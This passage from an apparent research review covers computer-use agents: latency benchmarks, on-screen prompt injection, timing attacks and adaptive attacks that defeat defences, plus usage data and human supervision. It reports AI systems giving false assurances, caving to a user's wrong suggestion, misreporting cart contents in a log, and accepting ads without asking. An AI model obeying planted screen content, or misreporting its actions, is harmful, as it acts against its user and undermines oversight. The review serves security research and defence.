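The paper's abstract gives the range of gains as 17 to 48 percentage points, but the range in its first figure starts at 9 because it includes Gemini 3 Flash. Li and Shi call that model "the lone exception" on the page that accompanies the code, *Agent-Computer Observation Interface (AOI) & DynaCU-Bench*. The model's 9-point gain is small enough that it could be due to chance. Claude's 82% is the highest of three runs, which averaged 78.7%.

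#### What produced the gains

A large part of the improvement came from the interface giving the model a tidy record of earlier steps and a list of the buttons and fields on the page, neither of which involves motion or sound. These alone raised Claude's score from 38% to 57%. Adding frames brought it to 58%, adding speech to 64%, and adding the notes to 82%.

Li and Shi tried five ways of choosing the frames, including one a second, three a second and a random selection. All five scored between 56% and 58%, so the method made no measurable difference, but the notes added 18 points. To find out why, Li and Shi had Claude write the notes and then discarded them. Claude scored 74%, which suggests that writing a note helps the model at that moment and that keeping it helps later, though the first effect was too small to be statistically reliable.

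The notes helped almost entirely on tasks where the key information was spoken, which makes them harder to interpret as a way of remembering pictures. Podcasts, meetings and phone calls gained 19 successes between them, while the five types of task with little or no sound, including dashboards and brief notifications, fell from 40 successes out of 50 to 37. Another comparison suggests that the frames also helped. When Li and Shi removed them but kept the speech and notes, Claude dropped from 82% to 72%. Each of these set-ups except the full interface was run only once, so the contribution of any single part is uncertain.

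Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 57% to 45% when Li and Shi added the frames to the speech, notes and list of page elements. They suspected that extra images of any kind make the model worse at choosing where to act, so they replaced the frames with pictures of random noise. On 50 tasks, the model succeeded 24 times with no extra images, 18 times with real frames and 17 times with noise. These results fit their explanation, although differences of this size in 50 tasks could be due to chance.

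More observation also takes time. With the interface, Claude needed about half as many steps, which halved its token use, but the average task time rose from 41 seconds to 46. In the games, its successes fell from five out of ten to two. Li and Shi say that the interface is meant for work at a human pace, not for real-time control.

#### Doubts about the tasks

Claude solved 38 of the tasks from static screenshots, including eight of the ten dashboard tasks, although Li and Shi describe their tasks as unsolvable that way. They made 12 more tasks with a different synthetic voice and real recordings of terminal sessions. Claude solved 11 with the interface and 11 without it. The version without sound passed all three podcast tasks, so those can't have required listening. The podcasts used Aesop's fables, which the model may have already known.

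### A watcher that interrupts the agent

In the NightWatch paper, Su and colleagues independently reran Li and Shi's interface on the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks that don't need sound. They removed the list of page elements so that every method worked from screenshots. A large agent scored 37.4% with the interface and 39.5% without it, and a smaller agent scored 34.0% with it and 34.7% without it. The extra frames and notes gave no measurable benefit without the speech and the list.

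NightWatch itself doesn't send the agent more pictures. Its small model, the watcher, receives ten frames a second and estimates the probability of each answer to its questions. Fixed thresholds then determine when the software steps in:

- While the agent reasons, the software interrupts it if the watcher is at least 50% sure that a dialog, an error or a different page has appeared. The agent starts again from the current screen.
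- Just before a click, the software cancels it if the watcher is at least 80% sure that the target has gone, changed or disappeared behind something else.
- After an action, the software wakes the agent with a new screenshot once the watcher is 99% sure that the screen has settled.

In one game, the agent had to click a cyan square among squares that kept changing places. The agent took 5.8 seconds to produce a click, and by then an orange square was where the cyan one had been. NightWatch cancelled the click, and the agent's next one hit the cyan square. In a game of whack-a-mole, the agent succeeded in all three attempts with NightWatch and in none without it.

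Waking the agent at the right moment is difficult because a page can stop moving before it has finished loading. Half of the screens in the OSWorld runs settled within 1.2 seconds of an action, but one in a hundred took more than 15.8 seconds, so no fixed wait suits them all. Su and colleagues trained the watcher on recordings, labelling a frame as settled if the screen stayed still for the next second.

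#### How much it helped

The evidence that NightWatch raises success rates is weak. With it, the large agent's success rate on the 49 tasks rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, or about seven more successes in 147 attempts, but results varied by four to five points from run to run. The ordinary agent scored only 33.3% when Su and colleagues rebuilt its fixed wait inside their own software, so two versions of the same baseline differed by more than NightWatch's gain. The smaller agent scored 34.7% with or without NightWatch.

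The evidence that it saves time is better, but the 33% cut on OSWorld-Verified applies only to time spent outside reasoning. Reasoning takes up most of the time on a task, so total time fell by only 8%, from 666 to 615 seconds. Nearly all the saving came from waking the agent sooner, because the software cancelled only about three actions in every 100 tasks.

Stale clicks are far more common when the screen moves. On OSWorld, the area around the target had changed before about 1.2% of the ordinary agent's clicks and other targeted actions. On DynaCU-Bench, with the cancelling feature switched off, the figure was 15.9%. Those changes were accidental, but someone could make them on purpose to misdirect an agent.

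The large agent failed 21 of the 49 tasks in every run, with or without NightWatch. On these tasks, the agent spent about nine seconds generating text for each step, and the notification or game had often changed by then. The watcher can restart the agent's reasoning but can't shorten it.

### Delay without pictures, and pictures without delay

An agent can fail a task because time passes while it works, even if it has no screen to watch. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone with 12 apps, including messages, a calendar and a cab service. The agent operates the apps by calling functions and never receives a picture of the screen, but the phone's clock keeps running while the model generates text. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who is supposed to order a cab, and has to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

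GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks. Letting agents make several calls at once saved time without raising their scores. These results show that an agent can act too late for reasons that video wouldn't fix, though they don't describe the best current agents, since GPT-5 dates from 2025.

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang et al., 2025) asked models to finish ten popular games from the 1990s using only the pictures and a description of the controls. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 0.48% of the test in real time. In a version that pauses while the model computes, the best result was 1.6%. Delay hurt the results, but the models could barely play even when the game paused.

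Models did better on games in the more recent Realtime-Bench, where the best result was 31.7% with the clock running. But eating five apples is a much shorter task than finishing a whole game, and the models also received labels for the things they could click. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't measure progress between 2025 and 2026.

### Better harnesses or models built for video

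All of these tests support the idea that an agent can be good at a task and still too slow for it. The tests differ in how often delay was the main obstacle. It was the main obstacle for Opus 5 in Realtime-Bench, but not for GPT-Realtime-2 in the same test or for the models that tried to finish whole games.

The largest improvements so far have come from changing the harness. When Li and Shi sent sound and screenshots directly to GPT-Realtime-2, it completed two of 12 tasks that involved spoken information. The logs contain almost perfect transcriptions of names and figures, but the model couldn't find the right fields on the page to put them in. When Li and Shi added their list of page elements, which describes the page in text, the same model completed 11.

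Harnesses reach their limit when the screen changes faster than the model can respond. Li and Shi's interface made results on the games worse, and NightWatch left 21 tasks unsolved because it was too slow. These results suggest a need for faster decisions, but not necessarily for continuous video. Claude scored 58% with one frame a second between steps and 56% with three, which is limited evidence that more frames don't help an agent that acts every few seconds.

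None of the tests included a system designed to take in video and act on it many times a second, so they can't show whether video-native models would do better. FDM-1, which receives 30 frames a second and responds within 11 milliseconds in its developer's set-up, would be an obvious candidate to test.

Researchers could separate the two effects by having one model play the same games at one frame a second and at 30, with delays of five seconds and a tenth of a second at each frame rate. A simulated clock can impose either delay, provided the game pauses during the model's actual computation. With a five-second delay, the extra frames probably wouldn't help, because the model could follow every movement of the mole and still hit an empty hole. If the extra frames helped only when the delay was short, video would be worth using only in models that can also act quickly.

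## Attack experiments on agents that read screens

The tests with a moving screen did not include an attacker. An attacker can mislead an agent by showing it text or images that it mistakes for instructions (on-screen prompt injection), or by changing the screen after the agent has looked at it.

Prompt injection works because a model receives the user's request and the screenshot as parts of one input. The harness can label the request as the user's, but the model still has to determine which instructions to follow. Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) note in *RedTeamCUA* that language models can't reliably separate a user's instructions from untrusted data. *MIRAGE* (2026) makes the same point about images, noting that anything a page displays can become part of what a screenshot-based agent uses to choose its next action. Agents can't solve this by ignoring all text on the screen, because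 they need to follow some of it to complete the task, such as an instruction on an airline's page to pick a seat before continuing.

### From planted text to harm

An attacker rarely needs to break into a website, since many sites let strangers post reviews, comments and advertisements, and anyone can send an email. Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, trace what can happen next. The user gives the agent a harmless task, and the agent comes across the planted content while doing it. The model treats the content as part of the task and acts on it with the user's permissions, for example by sending a private file to a stranger. The chain can break at three points:

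chance of harm = chance of reaching the content × chance of trying to obey it × chance of finishing

Each of the last two chances applies only to runs that passed the previous step. If an agent reaches the content in 80% of runs, tries to obey it in half of those and finishes half of its attempts, harm results in 20% of runs. Researchers use "attack success rate" for different parts of this chain, so their figures often aren't comparable.

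In an early experiment, *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added pop-ups to the screenshots of agents built on five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared. Their average success rate on their tasks fell from about 35% to 18%, a relative drop of 47%. Most of the drop came on OSWorld, where the success rate of agents working from plain screenshots fell from 15% to 3%. On a set of easy web tasks, many only a few steps long, the rate fell from 53% to 46%.

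The attacker in this experiment had a large advantage, because the pop-ups referred to the user's request. When the attacker had to guess the request from the screen, the share of steps in which the agent clicked a pop-up fell from 93% to 54% for one OSWorld agent and from 62% to 8% for a web agent. The 47% drop measures distraction rather than delay, because the pop-ups were already in the screenshots the model received. Su and colleagues instead cite it as the effect of a pop-up that appears between screenshots.

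Cao and colleagues tested attacks from start to finish in 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. Claude Sonnet 3.7, with control of a whole computer, tried to carry out the planted task in 59% of the Booking.com cases and finished it in 37%. On the BBC pages, it tried in 19% and finished in 17%. Agents confined to a browser did worse at resisting the attacks. On each of the three sites with pop-ups, GPT-5 tried in every case and finished in at least 84%. The browser agents were tested on different cases and lacked Anthropic's additional defences, so the comparison doesn't show which model is safer.

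Planted tasks worked better when they resembled the user's own task. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to carry out the planted tasks in 97% of cases when its job was to reply to emails, but in only 17% when its job was to summarise emails. Sending a message is a normal part of replying, so an extra message looks less out of place. Adding a warning to the agents' standing instructions made no consistent difference.

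### How capability affects the risk

Liao and colleagues connected a virtual computer to imitations of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site, and let the attacker write only where an ordinary user could. Their 864 tests pair each of nine everyday tasks, such as installing software with instructions from the web, with each of 24 harmful goals, such as leaking or deleting files, in four variations. Scripts checked the outcomes. OS-Harm, another test of desktop agents, uses a language model as judge, and Liao and colleagues warn that planted text can mislead the judge as well as the agent. VPI-Bench also used language models as judges, but they matched human labels at least 95% of the time.

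The software placed each agent directly on the page with the planted text, and an attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs. GPT-4o completed the harmful goal in 66% of the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 43% and OpenAI's Operator in 8%. The 8% applies if the user refuses whenever Operator asks about a harmful step, and the rate rises to 31% if the user always lets Operator continue.

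GPT-4o tried to carry out the harmful goal in 92% of the tests. In about a quarter of the tests it tried but failed, so only its lack of skill protected the user. That protection shrinks as agents improve. Liao and colleagues took 50 of the tests in which attacks had worked best and made the agents start from the beginning of the task. The attack success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 100% to 50%, mainly because the agent often failed to find the page containing the attack. The more capable Opus 4.5 seldom failed to find the page, and attacks on it succeeded in 83% of cases.

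The attack success rate was back to 50% for Opus 4.6. The model recognised the attack in 25 of 50 cases, compared with three of 46 for Opus 4.5, and every attack that went unrecognised succeeded. Neither rate is typical of ordinary use, because Liao and colleagues chose tests that had already defeated other agents. But the results show that a more capable agent can be more dangerous until it also gets better at recognising attacks.

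### One attempt and many attempts

Developers publish their own attack rates, sometimes in a system card, which describes a model's tests and risks. They can report results for the model alone and with safeguards added. For browser use, Anthropic reports that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The attacker adapted its attacks and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Each rate is a share of all the attacks the model encountered, so it isn't the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds.

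An attack that rarely works can still be likely to succeed at least once if the attacker repeats it enough times. The formula for launch clips, 1 − (1 − p)^n, applies here too. With a 1% chance of success per independent attempt, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

Two sets of published results show how real attempts compare with this formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the security firm Gray Swan measured Opus 4.5 at one, ten and 100 attempts in a general prompt injection test. VentureBeat reports figures from the Opus 4.6 system card for an agent that operates a graphical interface.

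| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

The measured rates are lower than the predictions because the attempts are similar. A model that recognises one kind of trick will probably recognise a reworded version too. In an extreme case, every attack might succeed on the same 1% of tasks and fail on the other 99%. The success rate would then be 1% whether the attacker made one attempt or a hundred.

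Attackers can raise their success rate by learning from failed attempts. *SIR*, by Xiong, He and colleagues, tested software that analyzes an agent's refusals to work out what blocked each attack. On 50 RedTeamCUA tasks against Gemini 3.5 Flash, hand-written attacks never succeeded. The software's attacks succeeded 8% of the time without feedback and 28% of the time after three rounds of feedback.

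Safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Anthropic's later models had much lower rates. An unofficial summary, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, gives a rate of about 0.4% at one attempt for Claude Mythos Preview in computer use, though some of its other figures are inconsistent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests. In a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

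Gray Swan's earlier comparison found attack rates as high as 92% among rivals such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Both models are about a year old, so these rates are weak evidence about the two companies' current agents. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

A defence can look strong because it was tested against attacks written without knowledge of it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes research on text-based attacks in which attackers raised their success rate against twelve defences from nearly 0% to over 90% by adjusting their text. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on agents that read screens.

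These University of Utah researchers put pop-ups resembling routine website notices on imitations of ten websites. Each button's harmful destination was in the page's code, where a defence that inspects only the screenshot couldn't find it. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded a file, typed into a false login page or granted a permission. In the adaptive version, a language model rewrote the pop-up up to nine times, using a description of the defence and its responses.

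The table gives some of the results for an agent that received only screenshots. Without a defence, the fixed attacks succeeded 92% of the time.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained detector of malicious pages (WARD-2B) | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Check of each action against the user's task (DeAction) | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Examples of safe behaviour in the prompt (ICD) | 36.9% | 69.8% |
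| Detector based on the screenshot's visual features and wording (SnapGuard) | 24.3% | 78.3% |

Across all the defences, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time. Most defences had hardly worked against the fixed attacks either, so adapting helped less than this average suggests. SnapGuard is the clearest example of a defence that worked until the attacker learned about it.

Zhang and colleagues in Utah also retrained the WARD detector on their attack pages. Successful attacks fell to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% for the screenshot agent and to 77% for an agent that also used the page's code. Users would probably turn off a detector that stopped their agent at three out of four ordinary pop-ups. The zero appears to have been measured on the fixed pages, because the original detector's rates in that comparison match its results on them, so we don't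 know whether the retrained detector could withstand a new round of adaptation.

The agents in the main test ran on an open model with only eight billion parameters. Attacks that succeeded against them also worked, on average, between 84% and 95% of the time against agents built on two other open models. This suggests that an attacker could develop attacks on one model and then use them against another. It doesn't show that the same attacks would work on Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, whose developers have far more resources for training them to resist attacks.

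Planted content doesn't have to contain an instruction. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) examines altered images that affect which item on a page the agent selects. A filter that searches for suspicious wording may miss such an image.

### Attacks on the delay

An agent that resists every planted instruction can still click the wrong thing. If an attacker swaps the button while the model is reasoning, the click lands on the attacker's button, even though the screenshot was genuine and the model chose correctly from it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw because the agent checks one state of the screen and acts on another.

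The average delay of 6.51 seconds comes from *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, a study of this flaw by Wenpeng Xu of the University of California, San Diego. Xu timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks, and the delays ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. With so few tasks, the true average for that set-up could plausibly be anywhere from about four to nine seconds. Even four seconds is enough time for the screen to change, because a computer can draw a new window in a fraction of a second.

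Xu then changed the screen one second after each screenshot and tested a defence that takes a fresh screenshot just before the click. The defence compares the area around the target, the rest of the screen and the list of open windows with their earlier state, and cancels the click if they differ too much. These are the results for Opus 4.6:

| Change during the delay | Misdirected clicks without the check | Changes caught by the check |
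|---|---|---|
| Small notice or dialog box | 0 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Window covering the whole screen | 30 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Window appearing over the button | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Invisible change to the web page | 45 of 45 | 1 of 45 |

The check caught all 180 visible changes, although such changes had misdirected only 75 of 180 clicks in the trials without it. It missed 44 of the 45 invisible changes and caught the other only because of an unrelated browser animation. The check compares pictures, so it can't detect a change that leaves the picture the same. To catch such changes, the harness would also have to inspect the page's code.

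The check took less than a tenth of a second and raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but those trials took place on a quiet desktop. The check cancels a click if about 0.2% of the pixels outside the target area have changed noticeably, which on a full-HD screen is roughly a square 64 pixels wide. A video advertisement or a live dashboard could easily exceed that, so the agent might never get to click. NightWatch cancels stale actions more selectively, because its small model checks whether the target itself has changed.

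Xu's attacker also needs to be running software on the user's computer already, such as a malicious program or browser extension. Such an attacker could often do harm without involving the agent. Websites are a more worrying route because the agent visits them as part of its tasks. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a hostile page can use the delay to move or replace elements, change the data they contain, or let a time limit run out. Changed data can defeat a limit the user has set. If the user allows $40 for a seat and the agent sees a price of $35, the page could raise the price to $90 before the agent clicks.

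The same weakness is common among browser agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that researchers found it exploitable in ten open-source browser agents. The review also describes a set of defences for agents in general that reduced the share of runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8%.

### What continuous video would change

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) attributes this weakness partly to the lack of continuous visual feedback. Video could help if the agent also acts quickly. An attacker who has 6.5 seconds to swap a button before an ordinary agent acts would have 11 milliseconds with FDM-1, at the speed its developer reports. A live model that receives one frame a second would still leave a gap of up to a second, plus its response time. No frame rate would expose the invisible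 changes that defeated Xu's check.

A model that watches continuously takes in more content from strangers. If planted text appears for a fifth of a second at a random moment, an agent that takes a screenshot every 6.5 seconds has about a 3% chance of capturing it, compared with 20% at one frame a second. At 30 frames a second, the text would appear in about six frames. A person supervising the agent might notice only a flicker, so an attacker could use brief frames to reach the model without alerting them. Sampling fewer frames makes this harder, but it also makes the agent miss genuine notifications.

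Attacks can also come through sound. With Li and Shi's interface, a sentence planted in a podcast or spoken by a stranger on a call would reach the model as part of the transcript. If the model repeated a planted instruction in its notes, the instruction could keep influencing the agent long after the original had left the screen.

These risks follow from how the systems work, but the attack experiments described above give no rates for them because none gave an agent live video or sound. Researchers could measure the risks by giving the same agent the same tasks and planted content while varying the frame rate and how long the content stays visible, then repeating the test with the content spoken aloud. They would also need to record how often the agent noticed harmless messages of the same length, since an agent that missed everything would seem safe.

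### What a rate of zero establishes

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and repeated trials give a rate for the attacks that researchers tried. A failed attack proves much less. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on imitation websites with hand-written versions of published attacks. None of 140 attempts succeeded, leaving out a banking task that had a faulty check. The highest success rate compatible with this result, at the 95% confidence level, is the value of p for which:

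(1 − p)^140 = 0.025

This gives 2.6%, and the same calculation for Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios gives 2.8%. Rates this low still matter because an attacker can show the same content to many agents. If 10,000 agents encounter a planted advertisement that works 1% of the time, it will mislead 100 of them on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

Both limits also hold only if future attacks resemble the ones tested. The researchers behind several earlier attacks never released their exact wording, so Saban had to write approximations, and the originals might have worked better. His automated search for more effective wording also failed, but it had only five attempts at each combination of task and attack and cost about $10 in total, far less than a determined attacker could spend.

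The same two models were much more vulnerable to attacks outside the browser. Saban's tests put harmful instructions in files that a coding agent loads for guidance. The average success rate was 33% against Sonnet 4.6 and 67% against GPT-5.4, and one method succeeded every time against Sonnet. Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. According to VentureBeat, attacks failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment, while the graphical interface was vulnerable. The models and attacks differ, so neither result shows that coding or screen use is safer in general.

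The attack success rate also depends on what counts as harm. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested models that use tools through text rather than a screen. When the attacker used planted text to pursue a fixed goal, a single attempt succeeded 0.8% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.7% against Claude Opus 5. When the attacker instead aimed for an incorrect result close to what the user had asked for, the rates were 13.7% and 3.4%, rising to 32.4% and 7.5% within three attempts. In the flight booking example, a test that checks only for stolen card details would miss an attack that made the agent buy a seat on the wrong day.

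## Use, supervision and incidents outside the laboratory

The attack experiments used imitation websites, whereas companies' usage records show which real websites people send agents to. Perplexity, an AI search company, has published some of these records for Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that clicks and types on pages for the user.

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed the records of Comet's desktop users from 9 July to 22 October 2025. Five of the six authors worked for Perplexity. The records cover hundreds of millions of queries, including ordinary questions as well as jobs for the agent. To see what people used the agent for, the researchers used software to classify all the agent jobs of 100,000 randomly sampled agent users.

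Productivity tasks such as editing documents made up 36% of the jobs, learning and research 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9%. About 55% of the jobs were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. The software's labels matched a reference set for 89% of topics and 81% of tasks, so small differences between categories are unreliable.

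Google's document tools, email, LinkedIn, YouTube and Amazon together accounted for 43% of the jobs. These are large modern services, whereas people who argue that agents need screens usually mention old company systems and government portals. For managing accounts, the five most common sites covered only 28% of those jobs. Nobody is likely to build a separate connection to each of the sites that make up the other 72%, so an agent that can use any page is more valuable there. Comet is a browser, so its records can't measure how much people want an agent for old desktop programs.

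The figures also combine screen use with other actions, because Yang, Yonack and colleagues counted a job whether the agent took control of the browser or acted on another program, such as a calendar, through an API or similar connection.

Early users also had a large influence on the totals. People with access from the first day were 4% of users but gave the agent 19% of its jobs. On average, they gave it nine times as many jobs as people who got access at the general release in October.

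The study leaves out business and government customers, people who deleted their accounts or opted out of having their data used for training, and anything done in private browsing mode. Those who deleted their accounts may include some of the most disappointed users. The study also leaves success rates and common failures to later work, so a request to Comet for an aisle seat counts the same whether Comet books the seat or the traveller gives up and books it by hand.

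*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), a later Perplexity study, does compare results, using sessions that began with nearly identical requests to the company's search service and to its agent product, Computer. Computer worked alone for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search, and the researchers estimate that it cut the time to finish a task from 269 minutes to 36. Users were dissatisfied with 55% fewer of Computer's responses than of Search's. These figures describe whole tasks, not how the agent carried them out, so despite the product's name they don't isolate the effect of computer use. Satisfaction is also a weak test of accuracy, because users may not notice errors.

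Other records mainly cover programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) covers Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Neither study is a record of screen use. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, concludes that there is little evidence about which environments agents work in, and that existing studies focus on American platforms.

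### Live video and blind users

None of these records covers live video. The most detailed evidence comes from *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025), a study of eight people using ChatGPT's live video feature. Six were blind and two had low vision, and they were aged 18 to 72. In two-hour sessions, they tried tasks such as telling spice bottles apart, finding an umbrella in a room, and locating a lift or a sheltered bench. Two researchers stayed with them for safety.

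ChatGPT did well when the scene was still and clearly in view. It identified which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa, and it helped one man tilt a bar to remove the glare from its label.

ChatGPT failed when it had to speak without being asked a new question. All eight participants tried to get continuous descriptions, and none succeeded. One man asked to be told when a bottle's main label came into view. ChatGPT agreed, but stayed silent as he turned the bottle all the way round. One woman asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before she found it.

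ChatGPT also gave false assurances about this. When a participant said he doubted it would describe anything new unless he asked, it replied that he didn't need to ask. It described the room once, then said nothing as he moved the camera. A false assurance is more dangerous than an admitted limitation, because someone who expects a warning may take silence to mean the way is clear.

Many of ChatGPT's directions were wrong. It told one woman that there was a staircase behind her, but the researchers' video showed none. It also changed a correct answer when a participant questioned it. It had read the scent on two spray bottles as ruby grapefruit, but when the participant asked whether it was sure the scent wasn't peppermint citrus, it said the label read peppermint citrus. The app displays a warning against using the feature for live navigation, but the warning disappears quickly and screen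 readers can't read it.

Some participants still found the feature useful alongside their own skills. A woman with some sight in one eye couldn't make out a building's glass doors, so ChatGPT told her to head for the bright area. She reached the entrance by following the light and listening for people coming in.

The study gives no error rates, and eight people would be too few for reliable ones. It also tested a system that is now out of date. Google's proactive video feature is meant to fix the failure with the spice bottle. Repeating that task many times with Gemini 4 Live would be a simple way to check whether it does.

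Researchers sometimes describe this silence as delay. In *Sighted by Default* (2025), three of seven blind or low-vision people who had used AI assistants named delay as a main barrier. One asked an assistant to say when it recognised a door, then pointed the camera at the door for a long time and got no reaction. But a system that speaks only in reply to a prompt would also have stayed silent at the door, however fast it was.

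Delay is a clearer problem in *TouchScribe* (2026), which describes a prototype that tells blind users about the objects they are handling. Of its 208 detailed descriptions, 194 (93%) were accurate, but users heard them an average of 10.3 seconds after the system recognised the gesture requesting them. Brief descriptions of what the hands were doing took about 0.6 seconds. A ten-second delay may be tolerable for identifying a jar in the hand, but not for warning of a bicycle on the pavement. The detailed descriptions came from GPT-4o, so a newer model might be faster. The participants' ages, sexes and eyesight match those in the ChatGPT study, so the same eight people probably took part in both.

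### Confirmation, preview and takeover

Companies expect users to supervise computer-use agents in several ways. Magentic-UI, a research system, combines most of them. When booking a flight, for example, the user can edit the agent's plan before the agent starts, watch the browser in a side panel, and take over the mouse if the agent gets stuck. The system asks for approval before an action that can't be undone, and it keeps screenshots for the user to review later.

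Commercial products differ in how often they stop to ask for the user's approval. Shrivastava reports that Anthropic's computer-use feature asks permission before it opens a new application and blocks some sensitive applications by default. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents' safety features, found that Comet performed sensitive operations without the approvals that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent required.

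The screen may change before the user answers a confirmation request. The formula for stale actions, 1 − e^(−rL), also applies here, with L including the user's delay. If relevant changes come once a minute on average, a user who takes 30 seconds to approve a seat has a 39% chance of approving one whose price or availability has changed. If the user is in another window and takes two minutes, the chance is 86%.

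The agent can take a fresh screenshot after the approval, as Google's sample instructions require, and ask again if something important has changed. But if each answer takes two minutes, the user would have to answer more than seven times on average to give an approval that still matched the page. The user could instead approve a range in advance, such as any aisle seat under $40. That approval would still apply after most changes, but it would leave more of the decision to the agent.

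Faster agents can act before a supervisor is able to stop them. People playing the games in Realtime-Bench took an average of 0.87 seconds between actions. If a supervisor took that long to stop an agent working at 30 frames a second, the agent could act on about 26 frames first. A preview of such an agent would mostly show the user what it had already done, so supervision would have to rely on stops before particular actions or on limits set before the agent starts. Android Authority's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see your screen, use your computer* reports that Google recommends such limits to developers, including isolated environments and strict access controls, alongside human checks.

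Today's screenshot agents usually leave several seconds between actions, long enough for someone watching to object. But in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), eight of twelve people at a large technology company who tried Magentic-UI said they would rather leave it running, do something else and check the result later, largely because it was so slow.

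### How well people supervise

The best-known figure on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which works mainly through files and commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the agent's permission requests, and says that people stop paying close attention after approving many. The 93% doesn't show how many people approve without reading, because a careful user would also accept most requests if most were harmless. To measure inattention, researchers would have to include some requests that users should refuse and count how often users accept them.

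Interviews show that some approvals are careless. One software practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. Another said that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Interviews are an unreliable way to measure attention, however, because people may not notice when it slips. In a preliminary study of twelve people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe paying less attention but might not recognise it as it happened.

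Anthropic found in Claude Code's records that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops). Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. The figures fit that explanation, but they don't show how many errors users missed. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

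An agent's actions in a browser can also be harder to check than its changes to code. A programmer can usually compare the old and new versions of a file and restore the old one, but someone who looks away from a browser may have only the agent's own account of what happened.

That account can be wrong. In one task set by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three added items, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. In a harder task, working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers had asked people to run three tasks at once, which must have made errors easier to miss, but participants also said they wanted to use such an agent this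 way.

The researchers then designed a new display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another twelve people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the older display were. With so few participants, the size of these effects is uncertain, but the result is a reason not to judge a preview or summary by how reassured users feel.

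Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested agents and people on pages with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes and confusingly worded questions. In one example, an agent that was supposed to subscribe to someone's posts also agreed to personalised advertising without asking the user, because it took this to be a required step. People who supervised an agent live avoided more of these designs than the agent did alone. But supervision took mental effort and narrowed their attention, so they still missed some.

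#### Letting another model approve

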